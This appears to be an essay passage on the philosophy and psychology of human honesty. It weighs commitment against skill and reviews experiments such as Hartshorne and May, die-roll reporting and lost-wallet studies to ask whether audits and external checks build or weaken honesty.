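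On this view, a virtuous person is like a good doctor or a good archer, which takes more than being good at medicine or archery. An archer who deliberately misses in a competition fails in her role, even though her aim is as good as ever. A lie counts against the liar in the same way. An attraction of this account is that it explains why people can't excuse a lie by saying they were off duty. Being a person among other people is a role that no one can leave, as a doctor can by retiring or an archer can by going on holiday.

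However, a commitment to a role is only as admirable as the role itself. Dougherty allows that "thief" is a role, and a confidence trickster who loved deceiving people for its own sake would be committed to his role and excellent at it. For Dougherty, people need practical wisdom to decide how their roles fit into a good life, so the comparison with roles shows that honesty involves commitment without showing what an honest person is committed to. To explain that, we need one of the accounts of honest motivation, such as Um's, which is based on respect for the other person's right not to be deceived.

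Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, treats motivation as part of expertise. He tells what he calls an apparently true story about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert. Before the last game of a season, a coach told Dalembert about a $50,000 bonus in his contract for reaching a certain number of rebounds. He was 18 short and had been averaging 8.6 a game, but he got all 18 by half-time. Birondo thinks that playing well merely for the money counts against Dalembert's expertise in a full sense of the word. He compares doctors who attempt routine surgery half-heartedly, and say they could do it if they really wanted to, with a man who says the same about being faithful to his wife.

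This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "expertise". Everyone agrees that Dalembert could get 18 rebounds in half a game and that he usually didn't. They also agree that Ben can report accurately but would not always do so without an auditor. Training Ben to write clearer reports would not fix his unwillingness, whether or not we call it a defect of skill.

### One ability or several?

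Robert Adams doubts that there is a single ability to be honest. In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), he asks whether the abilities and dispositions involved in honesty are as unified as the skill of playing the piano in different styles and venues. He cites a large study of children in grades 5 to 8, which found very little correlation between their honesty in one type of situation and in another. He thinks one plausible explanation is that lying, stealing and cheating on a test are wrong for quite different reasons, so a child might need different perceptions, motives and habits to avoid each. He therefore thinks it more useful to teach children what is wrong with each than to teach them that all three are dishonest.

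The abilities Nora has to learn support Adams's view, even though they all concern communication. She might become very good at stating probabilities and remain hopeless at giving people bad news. In this respect honesty is more like the decathlon, whose ten events call for different kinds of training, than like playing the piano.

But only the rules of the competition connect a decathlete's ten abilities, whereas Nora has one reason to learn all of hers. If she does not want to deceive people, she has to learn to notice misleading phrasing, admit doubt and plan how to keep secrets. Her commitment could therefore be unified even if her abilities are not. Adams could answer that her motives may be just as divided, and that she might care about deceiving her friends but not the tax office. That is possible, and philosophers can't settle by argument how often people are like this. But his explanation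 works better for the difference between lying and stealing than for differences between kinds of deception, since most deceptions wrong people in similar ways.

### How much of honesty is commitment?

Commitment seems to determine whether someone is honest, while skill determines how well she avoids misleading people. Nora was already honest in March. Hal, the salesman who lies only when it is safe, may be far better than she is at predicting what people will infer, but this doesn't make him honest or even close to it, as it would if skill were the larger part of honesty.

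The two are not fully independent, though. Suppose that Nora's manager explains the problem with the March report and she makes the same mistake every month for a year. Eventually he would have reason to doubt that she cares whether she misleads him. People who care about something usually try to get better at it, so Annas's claim about the drive to aspire is partly right. Dougherty objects that the best builder in the world could lose all wish to improve and still be the best. This is a good objection if the claim is about skill, but it is less convincing about honesty, because somebody who knew that she often misled people and had no wish to do so less would not be very honest.

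Skill is therefore at best weak evidence of commitment. Ada and Hal may both have learned how readers misinterpret figures, Ada so that she could avoid misleading them and Hal so that he could mislead them.

### What a checker can't score

The auditor would have passed Nora's report on March sales because the figure matched the receipts. To catch a false figure, he only has to compare it with a document. An omission is much harder to catch, since every report leaves out countless truths, almost all of them irrelevant. To find the one that matters, he has to work out what the manager will infer and what the manager needs to know, which takes the same ability he is supposed to be checking. He could require bookkeepers to disclose every large customer, but such a rule covers only the omissions somebody has already thought of.

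A checker who can score only what people say may also give them a reason to say less. Suppose the penalty for a false statement is 2,000, and Nora is 80% sure that a customer is about to go bankrupt. If she tells the manager that it will happen, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 2,000, or 400. If she says nothing, there is no penalty. She could avoid the problem by stating the probability, but the auditor can't tell from one outcome whether 80% was the right figure. He would have to compare a large number of her forecasts with what happened, and many important judgements come up only once.

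The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises another problem in *Transparency is Surveillance*, which is that public scrutiny can change what people do as well as what they report. He starts from Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, in which she warned that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". Head teachers, for example, may write bland and uninformative references. Nguyen takes her to mean that experts under scrutiny will act as before but invent reasons that outsiders can accept. He thinks the effect can be worse, because experts often act on reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they have to justify everything to the public, they may stop doing whatever they can't justify in public terms.

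One of his examples is Charity Navigator, an organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its history, it judged charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads such as staff and administration, which sounds sensible to someone who knows nothing about running a charity. Charities competing for a good score cut this spending so far that they could no longer work effectively. The managers may have known that they needed more staff, but donors had no easy way to see that they were right.

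Something similar could happen to Ada. After twenty years she can often tell from a phone call that a customer is in trouble, even though his payments are up to date and she can't say exactly what gave him away. With no audit, she would tell the manager she is worried. If she had to support every statement with a document, she might leave the worry out, or even stop paying attention to such calls. The figures would still be accurate, but the manager would learn less from her report.

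Nguyen is mainly concerned with experts who answer to the public, and an auditor is not a member of the public. He says the problem is milder when the people checking are also experts. An auditor who had spent twenty years making the same phone calls might know when to take Ada's worry seriously. Nguyen also stresses that transparency exposes real corruption and bias, and that it is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt. A rival might pay Ben to say he has a bad feeling about a customer. If the firm lets its bookkeepers report impressions that nobody can check, Ben's invented warnings will look just like Ada's sincere ones.

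## What do people do when nobody can check?

Glaucon predicted that nobody who had the ring would stay just. According to *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016), economists made a similar assumption for decades. They supposed that people care only about their material payoff, which implies that people will lie about what they privately know whenever lying pays and nobody can detect it. Ben fits this assumption and Ada doesn't, so it would be useful to know how many people are like each of them.

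Honesty without checks is hard to study because people who know an experimenter can tell whether they lied may behave as they would under inspection. To avoid this, researchers either check people secretly or look for signs of lying in the answers of a whole group, without checking individuals.

### Schoolchildren with answer keys

In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 children, mostly aged 8 to 16, opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one kind of test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' answers, then returned the papers with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. Comparing the papers with the copies revealed any altered answers. In another test, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very good score meant they had peeked. The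 researchers also gave out puzzle boxes that contained a coin and noted whether the coin came back.

This was a hidden monitor, since the children had no reason to think that anyone could find them out. It is also the study behind Adams's doubt that there is a single ability to be honest. Hartshorne and May checked whether children who cheated on one test also cheated on another. The correlation between two tests, which is 1 if each predicts the other perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all, averaged about 0.23. This is weak. If half of the children cheated on each test, about 62% of those who cheated on the first would cheat on the second, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

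Children were much more consistent when the tests were alike. A child who copied from an answer key once was likely to copy from a similar key months later, but her copying was poor evidence that she would also keep the coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn habits for specific situations, with no general trait of honesty behind them.

### Do honest people exist?

Seventy years later, philosophers used these results, along with experiments on helping and obedience, to attack the idea of virtue. Their view, called situationism, is that circumstances explain much more of people's behaviour than we usually suppose, and character much less. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense, and that people see character everywhere because they overlook the situation. John Doris was more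 moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002). He allowed that people have narrow traits, such as honesty when marking their own tests, but thought few have a trait as broad as honesty in general.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein had already replied to this kind of argument in 1979. A single act is a poor sample of how someone behaves, just as a single question is a poor test of arithmetic, and accidental influences tend to cancel out over many acts. If *r* is the average correlation between single tests, the expected correlation between children's total scores on two comparable sets of *k* tests is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 10, this is 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75. A child's results on ten tests would therefore predict her total on the next ten fairly well, although predictions about any one of them would still often be wrong.

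Doris accepts that totals are more stable but denies that this is enough. He seems right if the question is whether people are honest in the full sense. A stable total lets us rank children, and a ranking might be all an employer choosing between bookkeepers wants. But the child at the top of the ranking could still cheat whenever there was a coin in the box. The reply supports the view that honesty is a difference in rates, which is how Buss and Craik understood traits. It leaves open whether anyone tells the truth across the range of temptations that Pettit's account covers.

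The weak correlation also leaves open whether some people are consistently honest. Suppose that 30% of children never cheat, and that each of the others cheats on a random half of the tests. Then 35% of children cheat on any one test and 17.5% cheat on both of any two, so the correlation between two tests is (0.175 − 0.35²)/(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.23. Real children were surely not divided so neatly, but an average correlation as low as the one Hartshorne and May found is compatible with a large minority who are honest every time, and Aristotle's followers never claimed that virtue was common. Situationists have a stronger case against calling most of our acquaintances honest than against the existence of honest people.

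### Coins that only one person sees

In Hartshorne and May's tests, the children wrongly believed that nobody could check whether they had cheated. More recent researchers have preferred tests where nobody can. In the simplest version, each person tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and receives money if they report a particular side.

Suppose that 1,000 people toss a fair coin and 650 of them report the paying side. About 500 should have seen the losing side, but only 350 report it. If nobody who saw the paying side gave it up, the other 150 lied. The estimated share of liars among those who had a reason to lie is

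1 − (losing reports ÷ expected losing tosses) = 1 − 350/500 = 30%.

We still can't tell which people lied. Of the 650 who claimed the money, about 500 had really won it, so any one of them probably told the truth. The estimate also needs a large group. If 13 out of 20 people reported the paying side, the share would again be 65%, but 20 honest people would get 13 or more wins by chance about 13% of the time.

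The 30% describes only the people who lost, so it is not obviously the share of dishonest people in the whole group. The winners had no occasion to lie. We can only assume that about 30% of them would have lied if they had lost, but this is reasonable because the coin decided who lost. The method therefore gives an estimate of how many people in the whole group would have lied if they had all lost, though it can't show what any particular winner would have said.

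### Partial lies about a die

With a die, people can also choose how much to lie. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) describe a short experiment they ran with university students in Zurich at the end of sessions for other studies. Each student rolled a die and was paid the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. A franc was then worth about 80 American cents. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so that a number left showing on the desk would not reveal the first roll. The experimenters stayed out of the room.

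If all the students had reported honestly, about 16.7% would have reported each payoff. The table gives the actual percentages, including those from some variations on the experiment.

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (389 students) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Reports also anonymous (137) | 6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 24.1 | 32.8 |
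| Second time in the experiment (111) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| No die, free choice of payoff (34) | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 85.3 |

Of the students who would be honest whatever they rolled, one in six should have rolled a six, which paid nothing. Since 6.4% of all students reported a payoff of zero, at most 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, were honest in this sense. The true share could be lower because a few people might have reported zero without rolling a six. The reports also limit how many students would have claimed five francs whatever they rolled. Five francs was claimed by 35% of students, compared with the 16.7% expected if everyone were honest. If everyone who rolled a five said so, the excess came from students who would always claim five and from others who lied upwards. One in six of those who would always claim five will really have rolled it, so they made up at most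 (35% − 16.7%) × 6/5, or 22%, of all students.

That leaves at least 39% who were neither always honest nor always ready to claim the maximum. Some of them lied but claimed less than the maximum, since more people reported four than chance would predict. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these students were disguising their lies. To test whether this could work, they paid another 60 people to guess what the students had reported. About 60% of the 41 guessers who were new to the experiment expected no excess of fours, so a student who claimed four francs had a fair chance of appearing honest.

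Some students may have told the truth because they suspected a hidden camera, or thought the experimenter would draw conclusions from a high number. The researchers tested the second possibility by having students take their own coins from an envelope, seal the rest inside, and drop it into a box by the door, so that nobody could link a student to a report, let alone to a roll. The results hardly changed. This is good evidence against fear of the experimenter's opinion, but not against suspicion of a camera, which an envelope would do nothing to relieve.

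The students who came back for a second session give more reason for doubt, because the share who claimed four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. Perhaps some had feared detection and then learned that nothing happened to liars, in which case part of the honesty in the first session was due to a fear of being caught. Or they may have concluded that everyone else was lying. But the 25 students who reported three francs or less the second time had reported almost evenly spread numbers the first time, as honest people would. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use this group to estimate that about 35% of the returning students were honest both times.

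People also sometimes turn down money for reasons other than honesty. In the version without a die, the students could choose a payoff from zero to five francs, and no rule required them to take less than five. Five of the 34 took less anyway, presumably because they did not want to look greedy.

### Forty-four thousand people

Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. More than half of the participants were students, and the rest included bankers, children and nuns. To compare coins with dice, they put all reports on a scale from −1 for the lowest payoff to +1 for the highest, with 0 for what honest people would earn on average. The average report was 0.234; it would have been 1 if everyone had lied as much as possible.

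For a fair coin, this scale gives the same number as the estimate above, so an average of 0.234 corresponds to about 62% of people reporting the paying side and about 23% of the losers lying. The Zurich students score about 0.41, so they lied more than most. Abeler and colleagues report that, overall, people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. That doesn't mean three-quarters of people are honest, because someone who claims four francs instead of five also gives something up.

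Larger sums made almost no difference. The most that people could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and each extra dollar changed the average report by 0.005 or less. This is evidence against the simple theory that everyone has a price and that most prices are low. But stakes of up to 50 dollars reveal little about someone like Dora, who would give up as much as 10,000 dollars to report accurately.

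Making many reports in a row also didn't lead people to lie more, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the returning students in Zurich. The difference may be that those students had time between sessions to think about the experiment or discuss it with friends. When people toss a coin repeatedly, researchers can also learn about individuals, because almost nobody wins twenty times in a row by luck. On the website that accompanies their study, Abeler and colleagues report that fewer than one person in 20 claimed to have won every time. Most people's totals were close to or slightly above what honest reporting would produce, so people like Ben seem to be rare, at least when the profit is small.

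### Being honest and looking honest

These results refute the assumption that people lie whenever they would gain from it, but they don't show what stops them. Some may object to lying itself, while others may object only to looking like liars. The difference matters for compliance because people in the second group, like Miller's Ellen, need an audience to stay honest.

*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) varied whether the experimenter could check what participants reported. Participants drew a number from one to ten at random and were paid according to the number they reported. In one version only they knew what they had drawn, while in the other the experimenter could compare the report with the true number, although the payment still depended only on the report. Partial lies, in which people overstated their number but didn't claim the maximum,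 were more common when the experimenter could not check. This makes sense if people tell partial lies to protect their reputations, because claiming eight rather than ten may look more honest to someone who doesn't know the true number but not to someone who does. People also told partial lies more often when the highest number was less likely to come up, which made claiming it more suspicious.

Abeler and colleagues found a similar concern in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. Participants drew from an urn, and the researchers varied the chance of winning. When that chance was 60% rather than 10%, the estimated share of losers who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher. Someone who objects only to saying what is false has no reason to care about the odds, but if she also minds what people will think of her, she will find it easier to claim an unsurprising win.

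In another of their experiments, the draw took place on a computer that recorded the result, and people over-reported significantly less than when no record existed. The researchers used a procedure meant to reassure participants that a lie would have no consequences for them, such as exclusion from later studies. So a record seems to have restrained people even without a penalty. Abeler and colleagues compared these results with the predictions of many theories of why people tell the truth, and only two survived. Both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. In the simplest model that fitted the data, a person who draws one number and reports another number *r* gets

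*r* − *c* − *s* × (the probability, given *r*, that she lied).

Here *c* is how much worse she thinks of herself for lying, and *s* is how much she minds being suspected of it. Someone who reports truthfully avoids *c* but may still be suspected if she really drew a high number.

Ada would have a large *c*, while Ellen would have a small *c* and a large *s*. Both were needed to fit the data, so some of the truth-telling in these experiments was probably compliance in a weak sense, with the experimenter's opinion as the external constraint. The model describes a population, so not every participant necessarily had both motives. It also treats *c* as a single cost, which could represent respect for the listener, pride, fear of God or a strict upbringing.

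### Call centres and lost wallets

A laboratory is an odd place to test honesty, since everyone there knows that researchers will study what they do. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Daniel Nagin and colleagues, instead studied employees at an American telephone fundraising company. Their pay rose with the number of pledges they reported, so they could earn more by inventing some. To discourage this, the company rang back some of the supposed donors. In the experiment, managers varied how many of the detected false claims they told employees about, while secretly continuing to check, so employees saw a weaker audit than the one actually in place.

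Some employees made more false claims when the checking seemed to slacken, as Ben would, but a substantial proportion did not. Those who did tended to think the company treated its staff badly, which suggests that resentment, or a sense that the employer deserved no better, had weakened whatever usually restrained them. The others were not necessarily honest, since some may have made the same number of false claims however closely they thought they were being checked.

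The largest field experiment, *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), tested whether people would return lost property. Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, museums and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told the person at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and contained a shopping list, a key and business cards with an email address, and some also contained about 13 dollars in local currency. The researchers then waited to see who would email the owner.

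In a study by Cohn and colleagues, about 40% of people who were handed a lost wallet wrote to its owner when it had no money in it, and 51% did when it had some. In three of the countries, the researchers also tested a larger sum, about 94 dollars, and the share rose to 72%. Economists and members of the public had expected people to return fewer wallets as the sum increased. Cohn and colleagues explain the result partly by concern for the owner, since people were also more likely to write when the wallet contained a key, which was useful only to the owner. They think the rest comes from self-image, because keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when there is more money in it.

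One weakness of the measure is that people who didn't email the owner hadn't necessarily stolen the wallet. A later replication in China found that many people who never contacted the owner had kept the wallet safe. The rates for individual countries may therefore reflect local customs as much as honesty. This problem affects the finding about money less, because the same customs applied to wallets with and without money.

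People were less honest about newspapers. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe a field study of newspapers sold from an unattended box with a coin slot. More than 30% of the people who took one paid something, but the average payment was a third of the price, so these customers gave up about a third of what they could have gained, compared with about three-quarters in the laboratory. This may be because a person can take a newspaper without saying anything false, whereas a student who claims five francs has to lie. If so, some people may be better at what Dougherty calls communicative honesty than at the other kinds, which would fit the uneven behaviour of Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren.

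### Are most people honest?

Miller draws the most explicit philosophical conclusion from this research in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, where he says there is good preliminary evidence that most people are not virtuously honest. According to the abstract of his 2021 book on honesty in the Honesty Project's *Research Publications*, most of us have "a long way to go". But he doesn't think most people are dishonest either. He told Miller's Book Review (2026) that honesty requires good behaviour and good motives, while dishonesty requires bad behaviour and bad motives, so people who behave well from bad motives, or badly from good ones, are neither.

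People could also belong in the middle because their behaviour is mixed, and the dice results support this directly. At most 39% of the Zurich students would have reported honestly whatever they rolled, so most of them would have lied for a few francs on some roll. At most 22% would always have claimed the maximum. We don't need to know anything about their motives to accept that most of these students were neither honest nor thoroughly dishonest.

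The claim about motives needs more evidence. Miller relies on research suggesting that people cheat a little and stop when more cheating would make it hard to think of themselves as honest. In the best-known experiment, by Nina Mazar and colleagues (2008), people solved number puzzles and received money for each correct answer. Those who marked their own work claimed about 10% more correct answers on average, and nobody claimed to have solved every puzzle. If they held back only so they could keep thinking of themselves as honest, their restraint was also self-interested by Miller's standard.

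Part of the evidence for this explanation has not held up. Mazar and colleagues also reported that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, supposedly because this drew their attention to their own standards. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues found no such effect across 19 laboratories and more than 4,600 participants. Another paper that Miller cites claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. The self-image explanation is now less secure than the finding that cheating is limited, which Abeler and colleagues confirmed in dozens of studies independent of these two results.

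Miller's 2026 book, *The Honesty Crisis*, is about circumstances more than character. He finds the research on how often people lie encouraging, since lies are fairly rare and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of them. These figures come mostly from people's own accounts, and like Fay's and Gus's records they don't show how often anyone was tempted. Miller defines a crisis as a situation in which dishonesty has become both more appealing and harder to detect. He finds such crises in six areas, including graded homework, political news and sermons, which some pastors now plagiarise. If most people are in the middle, these crises are the right thing to worry about, since a society of people like Ada could do without checks and one made up of people like Ben would already have noticed the checks disappearing.

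He also says that the best single predictor of whether a student cheats is whether she thinks her classmates do. But when Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs about what others had reported by more than 20 percentage points, those people's own reports did not change significantly. Perhaps cheats tend to assume that everyone cheats, so the belief results from the cheating rather than causing it. Or perhaps classmates matter because students compete with them and share a school that may or may not seem to care about cheating, neither of which is true of strangers who took part in an earlier experiment.

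The restraint these experiments measure could have many sources. In the main Zurich experiment, 25 students reported rolling a six and were paid nothing. They are the study's best candidates for honesty, since each could have received five francs by typing a different number. Ada would have reported the six because it was true, and Kate because she believes that God saw the die.

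## Does external constraint build honesty or weaken it?

Suppose the firm keeps its complete audit for ten years and then cancels it. By then Ben might report accurately out of habit, or he might go straight back to falsifying figures. Ada might have come to rely on the audit, which for ten years gave her a reason to be accurate that had nothing to do with her own standards.

Few people doubt that constraints can improve behaviour while they are in force. To find out whether constraints change people, researchers have to look at what people do after a constraint ends, or in situations it never covered. Westacott's worry that closely watched people get no practice in choosing right is about how people behave without the constraint, as is the reply that good habits eventually become people's own.

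### Aristotle on habit and law

In Book II, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that nobody is virtuous by nature. People can acquire virtues by practice, whereas a stone cannot be trained to rise even if it is thrown upwards ten thousand times. People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Lawgivers therefore try to make citizens good by training their habits, and Aristotle thinks the habits people form in childhood make all the difference.

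In Book X, chapter 9 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle argues for compulsion because he thinks arguments persuade only people who already love what is noble, and most people obey fear rather than shame. He wants laws to regulate children's upbringing, because practices stop being painful once they are customary, and he thinks most adults need laws too. He adds that people resent a person who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but do not resent the law for requiring what is decent.

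This supports the audit less than it may seem to. Aristotle claims that upbringing forms character, but Ben is already an adult. Aristotle also claims that penalties keep order among people whose upbringing failed, but he doesn't say that the penalties make those people virtuous.

Aristotle also says that people become bad builders by building badly, so it matters what Ben is practising. His reports give him practice in accurate bookkeeping, but also in asking whether he would get away with a false figure. In a 1980 essay on Aristotle, the philosopher Myles Burnyeat argued that learners discover that noble acts are enjoyable by doing them. Someone thinking about the penalty could easily miss this. But after a few years, once accurate reporting has become routine, Ben may stop thinking about the auditor. His habit could then continue even if the audits ended, though he might break it the first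 time a false figure would earn him a large bonus.

### How control could replace a person's own reasons

On the opposing view, control weakens the reasons people already had to be honest. Ada might look back on ten years of audited reports and conclude that she was accurate because she had to be. She might resent being distrusted and feel she owes the firm less. She might infer from the expense of the audit that most bookkeepers cheat. Or she might decide, like Ivy, that accuracy was only ever the firm's requirement.

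People can also treat a penalty as a price. In a field experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for lateness. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt some obligation to the staff to be on time, but came to see lateness as a service they could pay for. Lateness is not dishonesty, but the experiment shows that the harm a constraint does can persist after it is removed.

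The social psychologist Herbert Kelman offered a way to tell whether influence has gone any deeper than obedience. Kelman wanted to know when the changes that people produce in each other are temporary and superficial, and when they last and become part of a person's values. He distinguished three processes:

- In compliance, someone goes along with another person to get a reward or avoid a penalty.
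- In identification, he goes along because it is part of a relationship that matters to how he sees himself.
- In internalisation, he accepts what the other person wants because it fits his own values.

Owen, a trainee, might report accurately through identification, because Ada does and he wants to be like her. He does not need an auditor, but he might stop if Ada left or he no longer admired her.

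Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested the distinction on first-year students at a Black college in an American border state, just before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. The students heard a recorded speaker argue that some Black colleges should remain all Black even if the Court ended segregation. Most of the students opposed this view. Kelman presented the speaker in one version as the head of a foundation that could withdraw the college's funding, in another as a popular student leader, and in a third as an expert on the history of minorities.

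The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. They signed one, believing the speaker would see it, and filled in another anonymously in the same session. They completed the third anonymously a week or two later, in a different setting with nothing to remind them of the speaker. Students who had heard the man with the money agreed with him more when they expected him to read their answers than when they answered anonymously. Those who had heard the student leader agreed equally on both questionnaires in the first session, but less on the later one. Those who had heard the expert continued to agree on all three.

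The design is a good model for studying honesty because it separates the effect of a watcher from the effect of being reminded of him. But Kelman measured opinions about a single message, not what years of supervision do to conduct. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) still described compliance, identification and internalisation as qualitatively different processes. If he is right, Ben's compliance will not turn into internalisation just by going on longer. Something else would have to happen, such as the auditor explaining who gets hurt by false accounts and Ben coming to care about those people.

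### Forbidden toys

Some of the earliest experiments on the lasting effects of threats used toys. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children aged about four at Harvard's preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, forbade the child to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild threat condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe threat condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys away and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby".

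Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart on average. The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror and saw no child play with the forbidden toy, so both threats worked. He then asked the children to rank the toys again. Several weeks later, half of them took part in a version with no threat, in which he took the toy with him when he left.

| Version | Liked the toy less | No change | Liked it more |
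|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat (22) | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Toy taken away (11) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. A child who has stayed away from a toy she likes wants a reason for staying away. A severe threat is reason enough, but a mild one isn't quite, so she adds another by deciding that the toy isn't so good. The severe threat left children liking the toy about as much as they did when they had no choice, so it seems to have worked much as a blocking device would.

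This is a change of taste, and it may have been short-lived. About 45 days later, five of the 11 children who had begun with the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had begun with the severe threat. This small difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman forbade schoolboys to play with an attractive robot, under either a severe or a mild threat, and then left the room. Several weeks later, a different experimenter gave the boys who had obeyed another chance to play with it, without mentioning the earlier threat. At least two-thirds of the boys who had received the severe threat played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had received the mild one. In two comparison groups, Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, and the severity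 of the threat made little difference to whether the boys played with the robot later. The mild threat apparently had a lasting effect only when the boys had resisted the robot on their own.

Of the studies using this method, Mark Lepper's 1973 experiment came closest to testing honesty. He forbade second-graders to play with a toy, under either a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, another experimenter invited them to play a game in which they kept their own scores and could win a prize only by falsifying them. Those who had resisted the toy under the mild threat cheated less than those who had resisted under the severe one. Disliking the toy can't explain this, since the toy had nothing to do with the game. Lepper thought that a child who resists temptation without much pressure may conclude that she is the sort of child who does as she should, and later act accordingly.

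If so, she may have gained something closer to Maya's wish to think of herself as honest than to concern for other people. That could still be the beginning of honesty in a child of seven. The theory behind these studies is more open to doubt. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a standard dissonance experiment with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Participants who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own opinion changed their minds no more than those who felt they had to write it. The experiment used adults and essays, so it doesn't refute Lepper, but his results come from a small group of studies that badly need repeating on the same scale.

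Even if Lepper is right, his results don't support leaving people alone, because the mild threat was still a constraint, and it was just strong enough to work. If it had been weaker, more children might have played with the toy and drawn the opposite conclusion about themselves. An adult using this method has to guess the least pressure that will work on a particular child, and a firm has to do the same for Ben.

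### Punishing the deed and rewarding the lie

Parents and schools usually threaten to punish misconduct as well as lies about it, so a child who has already misbehaved may avoid punishment by lying. In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared young children at two West African schools, one of which used harsh corporal punishment. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked about it, most peekers from the harsh school lied and kept up the lie well under further questions. Significantly fewer peekers from the other school lied. The parents had chosen the schools, so the families may have differed to begin with, but the result is consistent with frightened children learning to lie.

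Talwar and other colleagues varied the threat of punishment experimentally in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015), a similar study of 372 children aged four to eight. They told some children they would be in trouble if they had peeked. They also told some that telling the truth would make the experimenter happy, and others that it would make them happy with themselves. The appeal to the experimenter's approval increased truth-telling. The appeal to the child's own standards worked better when the child did not expect punishment, which is some evidence that a threat can make other reasons for honesty less effective. This does not show that penalties for lying have the same effect, because these children risked punishment by telling the truth.

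Stories about punishment may not teach much either. For *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues read stories to children aged three to seven before asking whether they had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, had no detectable effect. The legend of George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting that he cut down a cherry tree, made children more truthful. Praise is an outside reward, though, and the children may have been hoping for it.

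### After the ticket inspectors leave

*Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval, 2021) tested whether enforcement in one place affects adults' honesty in another. A research assistant on buses and trams in Lyon noted whether passengers validated a ticket or pass when they boarded. When one of them got off, a professional actor followed, pretended to pick up a five-euro note just behind them, and asked whether they had lost it. A passenger who took the note falsely claimed it from a stranger who had no way to check.

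On some journeys, ticket inspectors happened to check every passenger. Among passengers who had paid their fare, 32% took the banknote after a journey without an inspection and 51% after a journey with one. Among fare dodgers, the share rose from 53% to 67%. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that inspections made both groups less honest in a setting where the inspectors had no power.

In the uninspected group, fare dodgers were more likely than payers to claim the note. The correlation between the two kinds of dishonesty is about 0.21, very close to the average Hartshorne and May found between their tests of schoolchildren. A few minutes with the inspectors changed people's behaviour by about as much as payers and dodgers differed.

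Galeotti and colleagues think ticket checks may make passengers less honest in the street by suggesting that cheating is common. Passengers who had paid their fare were especially likely to take the note when the inspection team was large. Seeing a dozen inspectors at a tram stop may lead people who thought most passengers were honest to lower their own standards. Retaliation against the transport company can't explain the effect, because the company lost nothing when someone took the note. Fare dodgers might have wanted to make up for their fines, but payers had no fines to make up for.

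Their follow-up survey doesn't support this. Passengers with valid tickets estimated the share of fare dodgers in Lyon at 29% on average if they had just been inspected and 31% if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that people may attend to such information only when they have an opportunity to misbehave. That may be right, but it is hard to treat the size of the teams as evidence that inspections changed passengers' beliefs when the survey found no such change.

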